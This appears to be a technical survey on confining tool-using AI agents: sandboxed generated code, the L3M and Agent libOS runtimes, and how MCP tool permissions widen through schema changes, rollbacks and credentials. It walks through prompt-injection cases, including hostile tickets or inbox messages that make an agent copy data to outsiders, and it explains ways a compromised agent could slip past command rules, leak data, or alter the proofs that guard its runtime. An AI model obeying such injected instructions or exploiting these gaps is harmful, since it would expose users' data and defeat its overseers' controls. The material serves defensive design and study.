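A script that only combines actions must still run in a separate process from the adapter, or it may be able to read the token from memory. Checks must also apply to each request the script makes. A monitor that watches only the model's output would record a single request to run code, and a person who approved that request would be approving the whole loop. A script can also carry out harmful sequences of actions faster. For example, it could copy text from 40 tickets into one reply within seconds. Designers who want to forbid this, or to cap replies per minute, have to enforce the limit in the adapter or another trusted component.

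### Generated code that never receives the credential

Cloudflare has published designs on both sides of this line. In *Code Mode* (September 2025), Varda and Pai proposed converting MCP tools into a TypeScript API and asking the model to write code against it. They found that agents could handle more tools, and more complex ones, this way, perhaps because models have seen a lot of real TypeScript but few examples of tool calls. The code runs in a sandbox. It can reach only authorised MCP servers, and the model never sees the credentials, according to Nordic APIs' *How Code Mode Builds on MCP for Agent Tooling*. The agent combines tools that somebody else defined, so it is as confined as those tools are.

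A later version gives the model just two tools (InfoQ, 2026). The model uses `search()` to look through the API's specification and `execute()` to run code that makes API requests. According to Cloudflare's second *Code Mode* post, the sandbox has no file system or environment variables and blocks requests to outside addresses by default. Authentication stays in a function on the host, outside the sandbox. In an example from Cloudflare's documentation, the generated code calls that function with the `GET` method and a path for listing a site's rules.

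The credential is as well hidden as before, but the generated code now chooses the method and path. If the help desk offered such a function, the agent could request `DELETE` on `/tickets/9020`, and the host would attach the token. Hiding the token prevents someone from stealing it and using it from anywhere after the run ends, but the agent can still misuse it during the run.

| What the generated code receives | Who sets the limit | Reach at the help desk |
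|---|---|---|
| The functions `read` and `reply` | The adapter's author | 80 pairs |
| A function that sends any method and path | The token's issuer, plus whoever writes the function | 60,000 pairs, unless the function filters calls |
| The token | The token's issuer | 60,000 pairs, and the code may leak the token |

The second row can be sensible for somebody who wants an agent to manage a whole account and has issued a suitable token. The host's function is also a good place for a filter that allows only comments on the 40 tickets. With that filter, the function would be an adapter and would need to be written as carefully as any other. Even the third row is acceptable if the credential is narrow enough, such as a token for a test account with invented customers.

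### One entry point for generated tools

Agent libOS, the runtime for long-lived agents, follows the first row. Zhang lists generated code among the things the runtime does not trust to enforce policy. An agent can write a tool in TypeScript during a task and register it. The tool runs under Deno, which runs TypeScript outside a browser, and it can reach the runtime only through a function called `libos.syscall`. The runtime checks the form of each message and passes it to the same low-level operations that serve the built-in tools, and those operations check authority.

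Whoever sets up the host also fixes the remote addresses, credentials and connection settings. Generated code can pick a registered service by name but can't supply its own address or token. At the help desk, an administrator would register the reply operation, and the agent could write any number of tools that use it.

Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks, some of which registered and ran generated tools. None of the 119 effects was unauthorised. When the same scripts ran with a simple wrapper around each tool, 20 of the 29 effects that took place were unauthorised, and a wrapper that asked for confirmation still let through 20. These wrappers were deliberately incomplete, so the comparison is unfair to real products that use wrappers. The scripts followed fixed plans, so the tests show how the boundary handles known requests but provide little evidence of how it would handle an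 attacker looking for a way around it.

The agent's most likely other route to the outside is an escape from Deno. The runtime rejects imports and contains the tool's processes, but Zhang doesn't claim to have proved that it confines arbitrary TypeScript, or that it is as strong as an operating system's sandbox. The assumption that the agent has no other route therefore depends partly on Deno.

### How L3M admits a program

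Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, a paper from Amazon, try to settle more of the question before the code runs. L3M is a runtime for agents written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can also check mathematical proofs. Agents extend it in the same language, which allows the compiler to reject a program that asks for too much. The process has five steps:

1. **Grant.** A person writes a grant that lists what the agent may use, such as certain folders, code repositories and web hosts. The agent can't edit its own grant.
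2. **Tokens.** At startup, L3M creates a capability token for each authority in the grant. Unlike an API token, this is a value inside the running program, not a secret string. It carries its own scope, such as a list of hosts, and only the module that defines it can create one.
3. **Effect classes.** An effect class is a group of operations on one part of the outside world. `NetEffects`, for example, covers web requests. Its operation takes a network token as an argument, so code without the token has no way even to write down a request.
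4. **Program.** The agent writes a Lean file, for instance one that counts the TODO comments in a folder of code. The program's type, which is the compiler's description of what it takes and returns, includes a footprint listing the effect classes it uses. This list is the program's permission request, and a person can read it without reading the code.
5. **Admission.** At the next startup, L3M checks the file and, if it passes, offers it to the model as a tool.

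Admission involves three checks. Eisenach and colleagues call them the seal, the type and the surface.

The seal requires the file to be a single expression and everything it refers to to be safe, which rules out native code, homemade tokens and extra axioms. L3M checks the file's shape before Lean elaborates it, that is, before Lean works out the full meaning of the source. Elaboration can itself run code, so rejecting the file afterwards could be too late.

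The type check ensures that the program uses only the effect classes listed in its footprint, chosen from the 11 available to programs. A program that fetches a web page without listing `NetEffects` doesn't compile.

The surface check compares the footprint with the agent's tokens. If the grant includes no network access, L3M doesn't offer the model a program that needs it.

The program then runs with the agent's existing tokens. It can't open a shell or call the model directly. It can start other agents, but only through the usual gate, which never gives them more authority than their parent has. Each effect class has a provider, trusted code that checks the token's scope again before any of the program's requests reach the operating system.

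Eisenach and colleagues compare L3M with Agent libOS, which they consider the closest existing system. Agent libOS runs a generated tool and refuses bad requests as they arrive, while L3M also refuses to load a program whose type requires too much access. The early check makes it easy to see what a program can access, but the provider's later check is still necessary because a type doesn't specify which web address the program will build when it runs.

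### How narrow the tokens are

A sealed program can't exceed its agent's authority, but that authority may be broader than the program's action requires. L3M's network token lists hosts. If a grant includes the help desk's host, the token covers ticket 9020 as well as ticket 7316, because both have addresses on that host. To confine replies to the queue, L3M would need an effect class for tickets and a token that lists the queue's 40 tickets.

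The same limitation applies to Amazon's own cloud service, AWS. One of the 11 effect classes, `AwsAuth`, finds credentials that a person has configured and signs requests with them, and the calling tool receives the credential values. AWS, not L3M, controls which roles those credentials may assume. L3M treats this class as risky and by default sends every call to a reviewing model, but a program that uses the class still holds a credential and writes its own requests. The agent therefore defines actions for AWS, although it only combines existing ones for files.

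Agent-written programs can also limit what an attacker can do. In one of Eisenach and colleagues' patterns, the agent calls a sealed program instead of reading a web page that strangers can edit. The program gives the page to a second agent with no access to anything else, asks it one question, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as an answer. An instruction on the page can take over the second agent, but the first receives at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits from the second, provided the timing of the answer reveals nothing. The help desk could sort hostile tickets this way. The pattern fails if the first agent also opens the page, and it doesn't stop an attacker from causing a wrong answer.

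### Proofs, assumptions and arguments in L3M

L3M's guarantees about agent-written programs don't all have the same strength:

| Basis | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Proved in Lean | An accepted file contains none of the forbidden kinds of syntax. Everything it names directly is on the permitted list. Startup creates a token only if the grant confers that authority. |
| Enforced by the build | No other module can forge a token. |
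| Trusted | Lean's kernel, compiler and elaborator; the providers; six small C files; the Linux kernel; and programs such as Git. |
| Argued and tested | All these checks together confine a malicious program. |

Each proof concerns a single check. The seal is meant to cover everything a program refers to, directly or indirectly, but the theorem covers only direct references. No theorem covers the whole loading process, and Eisenach and colleagues state that there is no proof that a malicious source file can't affect the host while L3M loads it.

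This gap matters more for runtime code than for code written in advance. When a team compiles an adapter at design time, the compiler's input comes from the team's own developers. With L3M, an attacker who controls the agent also controls the elaborator's input. A bug in the elaborator could let the attacker act on the host before any token is involved. An operator could load new programs inside a virtual machine that holds no credentials, so that an attacker who succeeded would gain little.

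L3M's tokens also don't limit how much information passes through a permitted route. An agent that may read payroll records and fetch public pages could hide salaries in the addresses it requests. Eisenach and colleagues have a design for this but haven't built it. For each kind of data, the runtime would count the bytes the agent has read, and also the bytes it has sent since reading any. The leak could then never exceed the smaller total:

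leak ≤ min(bytes read, bytes sent).

An agent that had read 64 private bytes and then made two requests of 50 bytes each could have leaked at most 64 bytes. This bound holds only if every route is metered. It would also be loose for a help desk, where an agent that reads and answers tickets all day soon reads and sends many bytes.

### What the restrictions cost

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much work an agent can still do on Terminal-Bench 4.0.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that each run in a container. They chose 37 tasks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had finished in a median of an hour or less in a public run. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts per task, with up to 75 minutes for each. The "tame" configurations had no shell and offered only tools whose effects L3M can undo or whose reach a token limits in advance.

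| Configuration | Solved in at least one of three attempts | Tokens per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 4.43 million |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 7.70 million |
| L3M, tame tools and agent-written programs | 27.0% | 7.74 million |
| L3M, tame tools only | 24.3% | 6.17 million |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that tame tools deliver about two thirds of what the shell does, which is correct for the share of tasks solved at least once. But the tame configuration with programs had 18 successful attempts and the shell had 34, so by that measure the figure is closer to half.

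The benefit of agent-written programs is even less certain. On 37 tasks, 27.0% is ten tasks and 24.3% is nine, so the difference is one task. Five of the 18 successful attempts used such programs, although nobody had tuned the prompt to encourage them.

Neither Claude Code nor L3M with a shell had the tame restrictions, so those can't explain the gap between them. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap to their untuned prompts and tools. Claude Code's shell also had network access, which L3M's sandboxed shell lacks, and choosing tasks by Claude Code's finishing times may have favoured Claude Code too.

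In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed each shell call. The share of tasks solved hardly changed (40.5% or 43.2%, depending on how the system settled disagreements), but attempts needed about 85% more model calls. The agent and the reviewer failed to agree on 2.4% of the reviewed calls, and those calls would normally go to a person.

The experiment included no injected instructions or malicious programs, and Eisenach and colleagues say that no experiment adds to their theorems. It also tested work inside a container, not calls to a company's remote API. It therefore shows roughly what an agent loses without a shell, but not how well L3M would confine a support agent.

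### Tools that agents wrote without these limits

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) examined agents that write tools and keep them for later, with no attacker involved in writing them. Each of its 25 test cases targeted a different kind of vulnerability. The agent first received a harmless task, such as extracting an archive to a folder, during which it could create a tool and store it for reuse over MCP. It then received a similar task with a trap, such as an archive containing a file whose path leads out of the folder. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the second run was unsafe and whether the fault lay in the stored tool or in how the agent used it.

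| Model | Unsafe runs | Tool itself vulnerable | Sound tool, unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Mean | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

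The figure of over 76% in the paper's introduction is GPT-4o's result, the worst of the eight models. Each of the 25 cases counts for four percentage points, so only five cases separate the best model from the worst. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also the judge. The prompt may also have raised the rates, since it offered a reward for creating helpful tools and gave no instructions about security.

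All eight models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But in Wu and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark, the best agent produced working, secure code for only about a quarter of tasks, which suggests that the problem remains.

One of the created tools could easily have ended up in an adapter. A user asked for a function that checks whether a web address belongs to a given domain, and the agent wrote one that returns true whenever the hostname ends with the domain's text. For `example.com`, it correctly accepts `shop.example.com`, but it also accepts `malicious_example.com`, which is a different site. In the second task, the agent reused the tool to decide where to redirect visitors, and the tool accepted the hostile address. A correct check would accept only the domain itself or a hostname that ends with a dot followed by the domain.

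A Lean version of this function would pass all three of L3M's checks, because comparing two pieces of text requires no effect class. Its type would be accurate and its answer would still be wrong. Whether the mistake did any harm would depend on a limit outside the tool, as it would for three other tools in Shao and colleagues' examples:

| Tool | Fault | Effect of a token that a provider checks |
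|---|---|---|
| Domain check | Accepts a lookalike site | Blocks the agent's own request to that site, but can't correct a wrong answer given to the user |
| Archive extractor | Writes outside the chosen folder | Blocks the write |
| Folder sync | Deletes other settings files when the user wanted to update one | None, if the folder is within the token's scope |
| Removal of personal data | Leaves ages and postcodes in medical records | None, if the recipient is permitted |

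The agents built the last two tools for one job and reused them for another with different requirements. L3M could restore the deleted files from its record of changes, but it couldn't get the medical records back once they had left.

An agent can also adopt somebody else's adapter. Shao and colleagues planted malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects to make 371 samples, then asked agents to package each sample as an MCP tool. Six models each refused between 0.27% and 7.28% of the samples. Telling them to refuse unsafe projects raised the refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still left nearly a third of the samples unrefused.

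### Who writes the next effect class?

Sealed programs may seem too restricted to replace real adapters. Suppose the help desk's courier introduces an API that no L3M effect class was designed for, and the agent needs to look up parcels. There are three ways to let it do so.

If the agent writes a program that uses the general network class, the program can reach only the courier's host and do only what the courier's credential allows. That restriction is enough if the API only returns public tracking information. If the same credential can also cancel deliveries, a compromised agent can cancel them.

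Alternatively, a person can write a new class with one operation, `status(parcel)`, and a token that lists the parcels mentioned in the queue. The class needs a provider that builds the call, attaches the credential and returns only the permitted fields. That provider is itself an adapter, so it belongs to the trusted base, and its author has to understand the courier's API as thoroughly as the author of any other adapter. The types also don't help with surprises in the API, such as the @mention.

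Zhang's interface to Git offers specific operations instead of accepting arbitrary arguments, because Git's options and settings can select programs to run or places to send data. Its provider disables hooks, editors and several other features through which a repository could run code. It also stops if the active settings select outside helpers or filters. To make a change, the caller must supply a fingerprint of the repository's state from an earlier read, and the provider rejects the request if anything has changed since. An agent that first encountered Git in the middle of a task would probably not think of all these precautions, even with no attacker steering it.

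The third possibility is that the agent writes the new class and its provider. L3M rejects this in an ordinary program, because only a short list of modules may touch the operating system. An agent could still propose a change to L3M's own source code if its grant covers that repository. The proofs give limited protection here because, as Eisenach and colleagues point out, a change that would break a theorem can still build if it also rewrites the theorem. They therefore want somebody other than the agent to hold the specification. An agent-written provider would need the same independent review as an adapter written by a separate model.

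Sealed code doesn't replace adapters, but it can reduce how many a team needs. Once `status(parcel)` exists, an agent can write programs that check 40 parcels, sort them by delay or find the tickets that need an apology, and none of these programs requires new authority. Reviewers can concentrate on a few operations that interact with the outside world and leave the rest of the code to the agent.

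When the agent needs an operation that doesn't exist, it can describe the missing action, set the ticket aside and continue with the queue. Whoever reviews the request should treat the description as untrusted text, because it may have come from a hostile ticket.

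## How permissions widen when an API changes and the adapter is rebuilt

A reviewer approves an adapter for the API as it works at the time. The API keeps changing, and eventually somebody has to rebuild the adapter to match. With a compiler, this can take a single command, and the rebuilt adapter may let the agent do something that nobody decided to allow.

### From a new field to a leak

Suppose the help desk's team compiles `reply` from the API's specification. A settings file adds the queue check and fixes two fields, `visible_to = requester` and `format = plain`. The agent supplies every other field, which for now means only the ticket and the text. Permissions could then widen in five steps:

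1. **The vendor changes the API.** In version 2, a comment can have an optional `cc` field, and the server emails the comment to every address in it. Calls without the field work as before.
2. **The vendor updates the specification.** The OpenAPI file now lists `cc` as an optional list of strings.
3. **A build job regenerates the adapter.** The settings file doesn't mention `cc`, which didn't exist when the team wrote it. The compiler therefore treats `cc` like the text and adds it to the tool schema.
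4. **The old tests pass.** They cover the queue, the fixed fields, mentions and retries, but none of them sends a `cc`.
5. **The earlier approval carries over.** The agent's software stored it under the name `reply`, which hasn't changed.

A hostile ticket now asks the assistant to copy its next reply to an outside address. If the model complies while answering ticket 7321, the request passes the queue check, and the API causes two effects:

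*E* = {comment on 7321, visible to its requester; comment emailed to the outside address}.

*B* still contains only the first, so the adapter has become unsound. Dana needed a help desk username to receive a copy through an @mention, but `cc` accepts any email address.

This happened because the settings file lists the fields to keep from the agent, and such a list can't include a field that doesn't exist yet. If it had listed the fields the agent may supply, as a row in the interpreter's table does, the compiler would have left `cc` out. A hand-written adapter would also have kept ignoring `cc` if nobody had changed it.

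Some of the safeguards described earlier would interrupt the sequence, but a team can easily make them ineffective. A loader that runs only code with an approved hash would reject the regenerated code, unless the build system automatically approves any version that passes the tests. Snapshot tests, which compare each tool schema with a saved copy, would also flag the new field. GitHub (2026) includes a package for such tests in the source code of its MCP server. But a team that has just regenerated its schemas expects the snapshots to change, so someone may update the saved copy without reading it.

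Checking the description against the code doesn't catch the wider permission either. *REGAL* (2026), a design for agents that query a company's monitoring data, generates tool schemas, descriptions and retrieval logic from one specification, so the descriptions can't diverge from the code. But if the help desk did the same, the new description would accurately state that `reply` can copy other people, and a detector such as DCIChecker would find no mismatch.

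### Why compatibility checks miss the change

Tools that compare two versions of an API usually report whether existing programs will still work. Let *S* be a tool's old schema and *S*′ its new one, and let [*S*] be the set of requests that *S* accepts. The change is backward compatible if

[*S*] ⊆ [*S*′].

Every old `reply` request is still in the new set, so the check passes. But the check doesn't limit the requests that are in [*S*′] and not in [*S*], which are the ones an attacker has gained. Excluding them would require the opposite condition, [*S*′] ⊆ [*S*]. A change that adds requests and breaks none always passes the check but fails this condition.

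Some changes to `reply` show how the two tests come apart:

| Change | Do old calls still work? | Can the agent make new requests? |
|---|---|---|
| Add an optional `cc` | Yes | Yes |
| Add a required `cc` | No | Yes |
| Cut the longest permitted text from 2,000 characters to 500 | Not all of them | No |
| Reword the tool's description | Yes | No |

The first change is the dangerous one, but it triggers no alarm, while the third would trigger a compatibility alarm even though it only restricts the agent.

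*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) refines the second test, because not every new request matters. It calls an argument authority-bearing if its value can change what the action applies to, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how the action runs. The page size for search results, for example, is not authority-bearing.

They also compare the values that take effect, since an agent can leave an argument out. An omitted argument takes the default declared in the schema. If the schema declares none, its value is ⊥, which means that the server decides. Let *K* be the set of authority-bearing arguments, and let π_K[*S*] be the combinations of effective values those arguments can have under *S*. The new schema gives the agent no new authority that the schema can reveal if

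π_K[*S*′] ⊆ π_K[*S*].

The old schema for `reply` rejects undeclared fields, so `cc` can only be ⊥. The new schema allows ⊥ or any list of addresses, so the condition fails. Effective values also matter when a vendor changes only a default. Two schemas can accept the same requests even though an omitted `visible_to` means `requester` in one and `everyone` in the other.

### Other ways for permissions to widen

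| Route | Example at the help desk | Does the tool's input schema reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| New optional field | `cc` appears | Yes |
| Larger set of values | `ticket` accepts text as well as numbers | Yes |
| Object opened to undeclared fields | The adapter forwards any extra field to the API | Yes, but not which fields will work |
| Changed default | An omitted `visible_to` now means `everyone` | Only if the schema declares the default |
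| New endpoint that an old credential covers | Version 2 can export all tickets, and the token's read permission allows it | No |
| Changed behaviour behind an identical schema | The server starts processing mentions in plain text | No |

Responses can widen too. If version 2 of the API adds a date of birth to each ticket record, an adapter that returns whole records passes it to the model, even though the request hasn't changed.

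A developer opens an object by removing the rule that forbids extra fields. This change is easy to overlook because the schema may become shorter. The agent can then send `cc` whether or not the schema mentions it. If a later version declares `cc`, a comparison with the opened version could count it as a field the agent could already send. Ameur and colleagues call this two-step laundering.

When an argument accepts new values, an existing tool name can come to cover new operations. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) merged several tools for reviewing pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, into one called `pull_request_review_write`. Its `method` argument selects the operation. If a later release adds another method, a client that stores approvals by tool name will treat the new operation as approved. The tool's summary can also be out of date. In version 1.4.0, it mentions creating,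 submitting and deleting reviews, but not the methods that resolve and unresolve discussion threads, which appear in the entry for another argument.

The same server routinely gains new optional fields. In January, GitHub (2026) announced that two tools that assign work to its coding agent, Copilot, would accept a `base_ref`, which selects the branch where Copilot starts. One of them also gained a field for custom instructions. Both fields are useful, and old calls work without them. But the instructions field lets one agent write instructions for another, so an attacker who controls the first agent could steer the second without editing the issue that people see.

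### Widening in 604 server releases

Ameur and colleagues looked for compatible widenings in real MCP servers. They took the official reference servers and the 15 most downloaded third-party servers on npm, a public package registry, that listed their tools when given dummy credentials. They sampled at most 20 stable releases of each server, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They installed each release, requested its tool list and compared the lists from successive releases. Of the 657 releases, 604 returned a list, and these came from 39 servers.

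| Schema changes to existing tools | Number |
|---|---|
| All changes | 1,197 |
| Backward compatible | 580 |
| Compatible, and widening some argument or admitting undeclared fields | 412 |
| Compatible, and adding or widening an authority-bearing argument | At least 76 |

Of the compatible changes, 412 (71%) let an agent send something new, and at least 76 (13%) did so through an argument that carries authority. The smaller count is a better guide to danger, because the larger one includes additions to any argument, and many of those are harmless.

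Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents run commands on a user's computer, is one example. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` field, which could be any string. Old calls still worked, but rules about commands are usually written for a particular shell. A rule that blocks `rm`, which deletes files on Unix systems, wouldn't block `Remove-Item`, which does the same in PowerShell, so an agent that can choose the shell could get around the rule.

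In other confirmed cases, Firecrawl, a tool for reading websites, gained a `webhookUrl`, and a GitLab server gained a `target_project_id`. Ameur and colleagues checked these cases by comparing schemas and didn't run the servers, so they established what an agent could request but not what would have happened if it had.

Permissions most often widened when an object that had rejected undeclared fields gained a new field (167 tools), a set of allowed values grew (134), or an object began accepting undeclared fields (129). A tool could be counted in more than one of these groups. Only one compatible change altered a default, though the study covered only defaults declared in schemas.

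The authority-bearing changes are also concentrated in a few packages. A labelling program that searches for suspicious argument names flagged 84 tools, all in third-party servers from six packages. Two packages accounted for 62 of them. One of the two, a server for automating mobile devices, had added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools, so a single decision by its developers could count dozens of times. When Ameur and colleagues resampled the packages at random, the flagged share of compatible changes ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%.

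The figure of 76 comes from manually correcting the program's results. Two of the study's authors separately labelled 176 arguments and agreed on 84% of them, and a third settled the disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the 84 changes the program had flagged and found 10 it had missed, including one with an argument called `saveScript`. The figure is a minimum because they looked for missed cases only among newly added arguments, not among widened ones. Labellers from outside the study might classify some changes differently.

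Ameur and colleagues describe the pilot as evidence that such changes exist, not as an estimate of how common they are. They didn't choose the servers at random, and they left out servers that run over the web. They also finalized their classifier after seeing the data. They disclose that Claude drafted the paper and wrote its code under their direction, but that people did the labelling without AI.

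### What clients do with a widened tool

A wider schema would do less harm if the agent's software detected it and prompted the user again. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products at the end of September 2026. To test the ones they could run, they built a server with a file-reading tool and widened the tool mid-session. The new version lost its sandbox restriction and gained a `webhookUrl`, but kept the same name and description.

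| Product | How they examined it | What happens when a schema widens |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript kit | Ran it and read its source | Sends the widened call, and reports the change only to applications that ask for such notices |
| MCP's Python kit | Ran it and read its source | The same |
| Vercel AI SDK | Ran it and read its source | Accepts the change silently, unless a developer turns on a check that reports any change |
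| VS Code | Read its source | Keeps the approval, because the tool's identifier comes from its name |
| Claude Code | Read its documentation | Refreshes the tool list and matches permission rules by tool name |
| Claude Desktop | Read its documentation | Unknown |
| Cursor | Read its documentation | Unknown |
| mcp-scan, a security scanner | Ran it and read its source | Gives no warning, because it compares only descriptions |

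None of the six products with a known result asks for approval again when a tool widens. The first three are kits for building applications, though, so a developer could add a check. The entry for Claude Code is based on documentation, so the product's actual behaviour may differ. The result for mcp-scan is for version 0.4.2, and its developers have since removed the comparison.

Storing approvals by name spares users a question about every release, which few want to answer, but it also means they approve whatever the name later refers to. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a system may evaluate authorisation for one configuration and then run the next call in another.

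Ameur and colleagues also staged an attack much like the one on the help desk. A tool for sending reports accepted only a team address until an update let it copy other recipients. A message in the agent's inbox contained an instruction to forward reports to an outsider. A client that checked only for compatibility let the report go out. The experiment used a script that always obeyed the instruction in place of a real model, so it shows that this client wouldn't stop the call, but not how often a real model would make it.

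### When the older version is the dangerous one

Permissions can also widen when a team goes back to an earlier release. Kim and Kang recorded a public default in version 1.3.0 of GitHub's MCP server, and GitHub's documentation confirms that the default in version 1.4.0 is private. Version 2.0.0-beta.31 of the Azure server always enabled public network access, and beta.32 added an option that turns it off by default. Kim and Kang's recordings are the only evidence for the Azure defaults and GitHub's older one.

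In both cases the upgrade made the agent safer, and undoing it would let the same request do more. Teams often roll back in a hurry, after a new release breaks something. The agent's current instructions and tests may have been written for the newer default, so the older version needs another review even if somebody approved it months ago.

A team can run both versions at once. Kim and Kang put two old and two new copies of GitHub's server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among machines without reading them. The model had seen the new tool description and correctly left out `private`. Whenever the balancer sent the model's call to an old copy, that copy tried to create a public repository. In another test, they rolled every copy back to the old version while approved calls were waiting, and each of those calls then became a request for a public repository.

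Setting the field explicitly prevents this with GitHub's server but may not with Azure's. The older Azure release doesn't use the network option, so an adapter can set the right value and still get public access after a rollback.

A default can also change between a user's approval and the call. Kim and Kang had GPT-5.6 Sol request an artificial tool with no arguments, when the default recipient was safe. While the request waited for permission, they changed the default to a protected recipient that the request was never meant to reach. All 12 requests held this way went to the new recipient. Kim and Kang propose tying each pending call to the version the model saw when it made the request.

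The repairs to the reference Git server and to DBHub's read-only mode changed behaviour without changing the schema, and here too the newer version was safer. Neither is an example of an upgrade that made a tool less safe, but such an upgrade could also leave the schema unchanged, and someone would have to test the tool's effects to detect it.

### Credentials that gain power

The permissions of a credential, *P*(*c*), can grow while the adapter's code, schema and token all stay the same. For example, the automated systems of Amazon Web Services (AWS) support staff use a role whose permissions come from a policy that AWS maintains. According to AWS (2021), this policy mistakenly included permission to read customers' files in S3, AWS's storage service, from 23:48 UTC on 21 December 2021 until 08:23 the next morning.

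AWS reversed the change and stated that nobody had used or could have used the permission. Only a small set of support systems can take on the role, and those systems have no function for reading S3 files. The credential permitted too much for over eight and a half hours, but the code that used it had no way to use the extra permission. An adapter should restrict a confined agent in the same way. If the role had belonged to an adapter with a function that sends any method and path, the agent could have read the files. The claim about non-use is AWS's own, though AWS notes that changes to its policies are public and that its logs record access to S3 files. AWS was still updating the policy in December 2025.

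The Google case lasted longer and exposed data. For years, Google had told developers that its API keys weren't secrets and that they could put them in a website's public code, for example to display a map. Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that when somebody enabled the API for Google's Gemini models in a project, the project's existing unrestricted keys began to work for Gemini too, without any notice to their owners. Anyone who copied a key from a web page could then read files that the owner had uploaded to Gemini, or run up charges.

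Leon's company, Truffle Security, found 2,863 such keys in a public archive of web pages from November 2025. One was on the website of a Google product and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. When the researchers tried it, the API returned its list of models. Google first said this was intended, then reclassified the report as a bug a week later and eventually labelled it a privilege escalation. Truffle Security sells tools for finding leaked keys, so it had a commercial interest in the story, but Google's actions support the main claim.

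Google has rejected unrestricted keys for the Gemini API since 19 June 2026. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Google also plans to stop accepting ordinary keys for that API by September and require a new type of key that works only with Gemini by default.

A key could be used with every API enabled in its project unless somebody had restricted it, so its permissions could grow at any time. Somebody in the project deliberately enabled Gemini, often for an unrelated prototype, and the person responsible for an adapter might never have heard about it. That person wouldn't have discovered the change by reading the adapter's code or checking that its key was the same.

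Broad permission categories create the same risk on a smaller scale. According to GitHub's documentation for version 1.4.0, listing commits, creating repositories and deleting files all require only the `repo` permission. If a later release adds another tool that needs only `repo`, the token an administrator issued for today's tools will work for it too. An operator who has enabled a whole group of tools, rather than individual ones, could get the new tool without changing any setting. At the help desk, a compiler that turns every endpoint into a tool would likewise add the ticket export in version 2 without any change to the settings.

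### Adapters that a model rebuilds

The SchemaCaps pilot measured changes between published releases of MCP servers. Developers may have written some of those releases with language models, but the study doesn't separate these from the rest. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often an adapter gains authority when a model regenerates it after an API change.

The rate could be higher or lower than for a compiler. A model given the written limit for `reply` might leave out `cc` because it breaks that limit, or add it because the vendor's guide recommends it. A compiler's output should change only where the specification or its settings have changed, but a model asked to rebuild an adapter may rewrite the whole adapter, and could drop the queue check even though it is unrelated to version 2.

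The closest work studies whether software keeps working when interfaces change. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) changed tool interfaces without changing what the tools did, for example by renaming arguments, and measured how often models then made bad calls. In its main runs, a validator could detect 20 of the 22 resulting failures on one set of tasks and all 45 on another. Validation works well there because the bad calls break the interface's rules, but it would not catch a reply with an unwanted `cc`, which breaks none of those rules.

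*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studies models that repair code after an API change, focusing on repairs that pass the release check and then fail silently. It keeps the task fixed while the API changes, and varies the check that decides whether a repair can be released. It also cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. A model rebuilding the help desk's adapter would probably notice a call that stopped working, but it would get no error from a new field that works.

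A similar experiment could measure authority directly. Researchers would give a model an old adapter, its written limits and the specification of a new API version that adds fields such as `cc` or `shell`. They would then count how often the rebuilt adapter lets the agent set those fields and how often it omits an old check. Repeating the test without the written limits would show how much the model relies on them.

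## Rules for deciding when a changed adapter needs new approval

The help desk's `cc` field was added without new approval because the agent's software stored the earlier approval under the name `reply` and never rechecked it. Requiring approval for every change would catch `cc`, but someone would also have to read hundreds of harmless edits. Requiring it for fewer changes would save time, provided a program can recognise which ones a person should review.

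### Pinning the approved definition

The strictest rule ties an approval to the exact definition a person saw. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes this for MCP as a defence against the "rug pull", in which a developer changes a tool after users have approved it. The developer signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. The user's client checks the signature, asks the user to approve the tool, and stores the version number with a hash of the definition. The client asks again if a later definition has a higher version number, or the same number and a different hash.

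This rule would stop the rebuilt `reply`, because adding `cc` to the schema changes the hash. A definition can also include a hash of the API specification behind the tool. Version 2 of the help desk's API would then trigger a new approval request even if the adapter ignored `cc`.

But the client can check only the definition. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number while its developer changes the server's code to search the user's documents and upload some of them. They require a new signed version for any change in what a tool does, but if a dishonest developer leaves the definition unchanged, the hash still matches. ETDI lets each client decide whether to allow, warn about or block an older version. Rolling back GitHub's server can restore a public default, so an older version should need approval just as a newer one does.

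Pinning triggers many approval requests. Ameur and colleagues used their 604 server releases to count how many requests each rule would have triggered for tools that existed both before and after an update. Pinning the whole definition would have triggered 2,004, of which 807 concerned only a new description or title. Pinning only the input schema would have triggered 1,197, but it would have missed changes to descriptions, which the model reads and where an attacker can put instructions.

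### Accepting compatible changes

A team could instead request new approval only when an update might break old calls. On the same releases, this rule triggered 617 approval requests, but none for the 412 compatible changes that, like `cc`, let an agent send something new.

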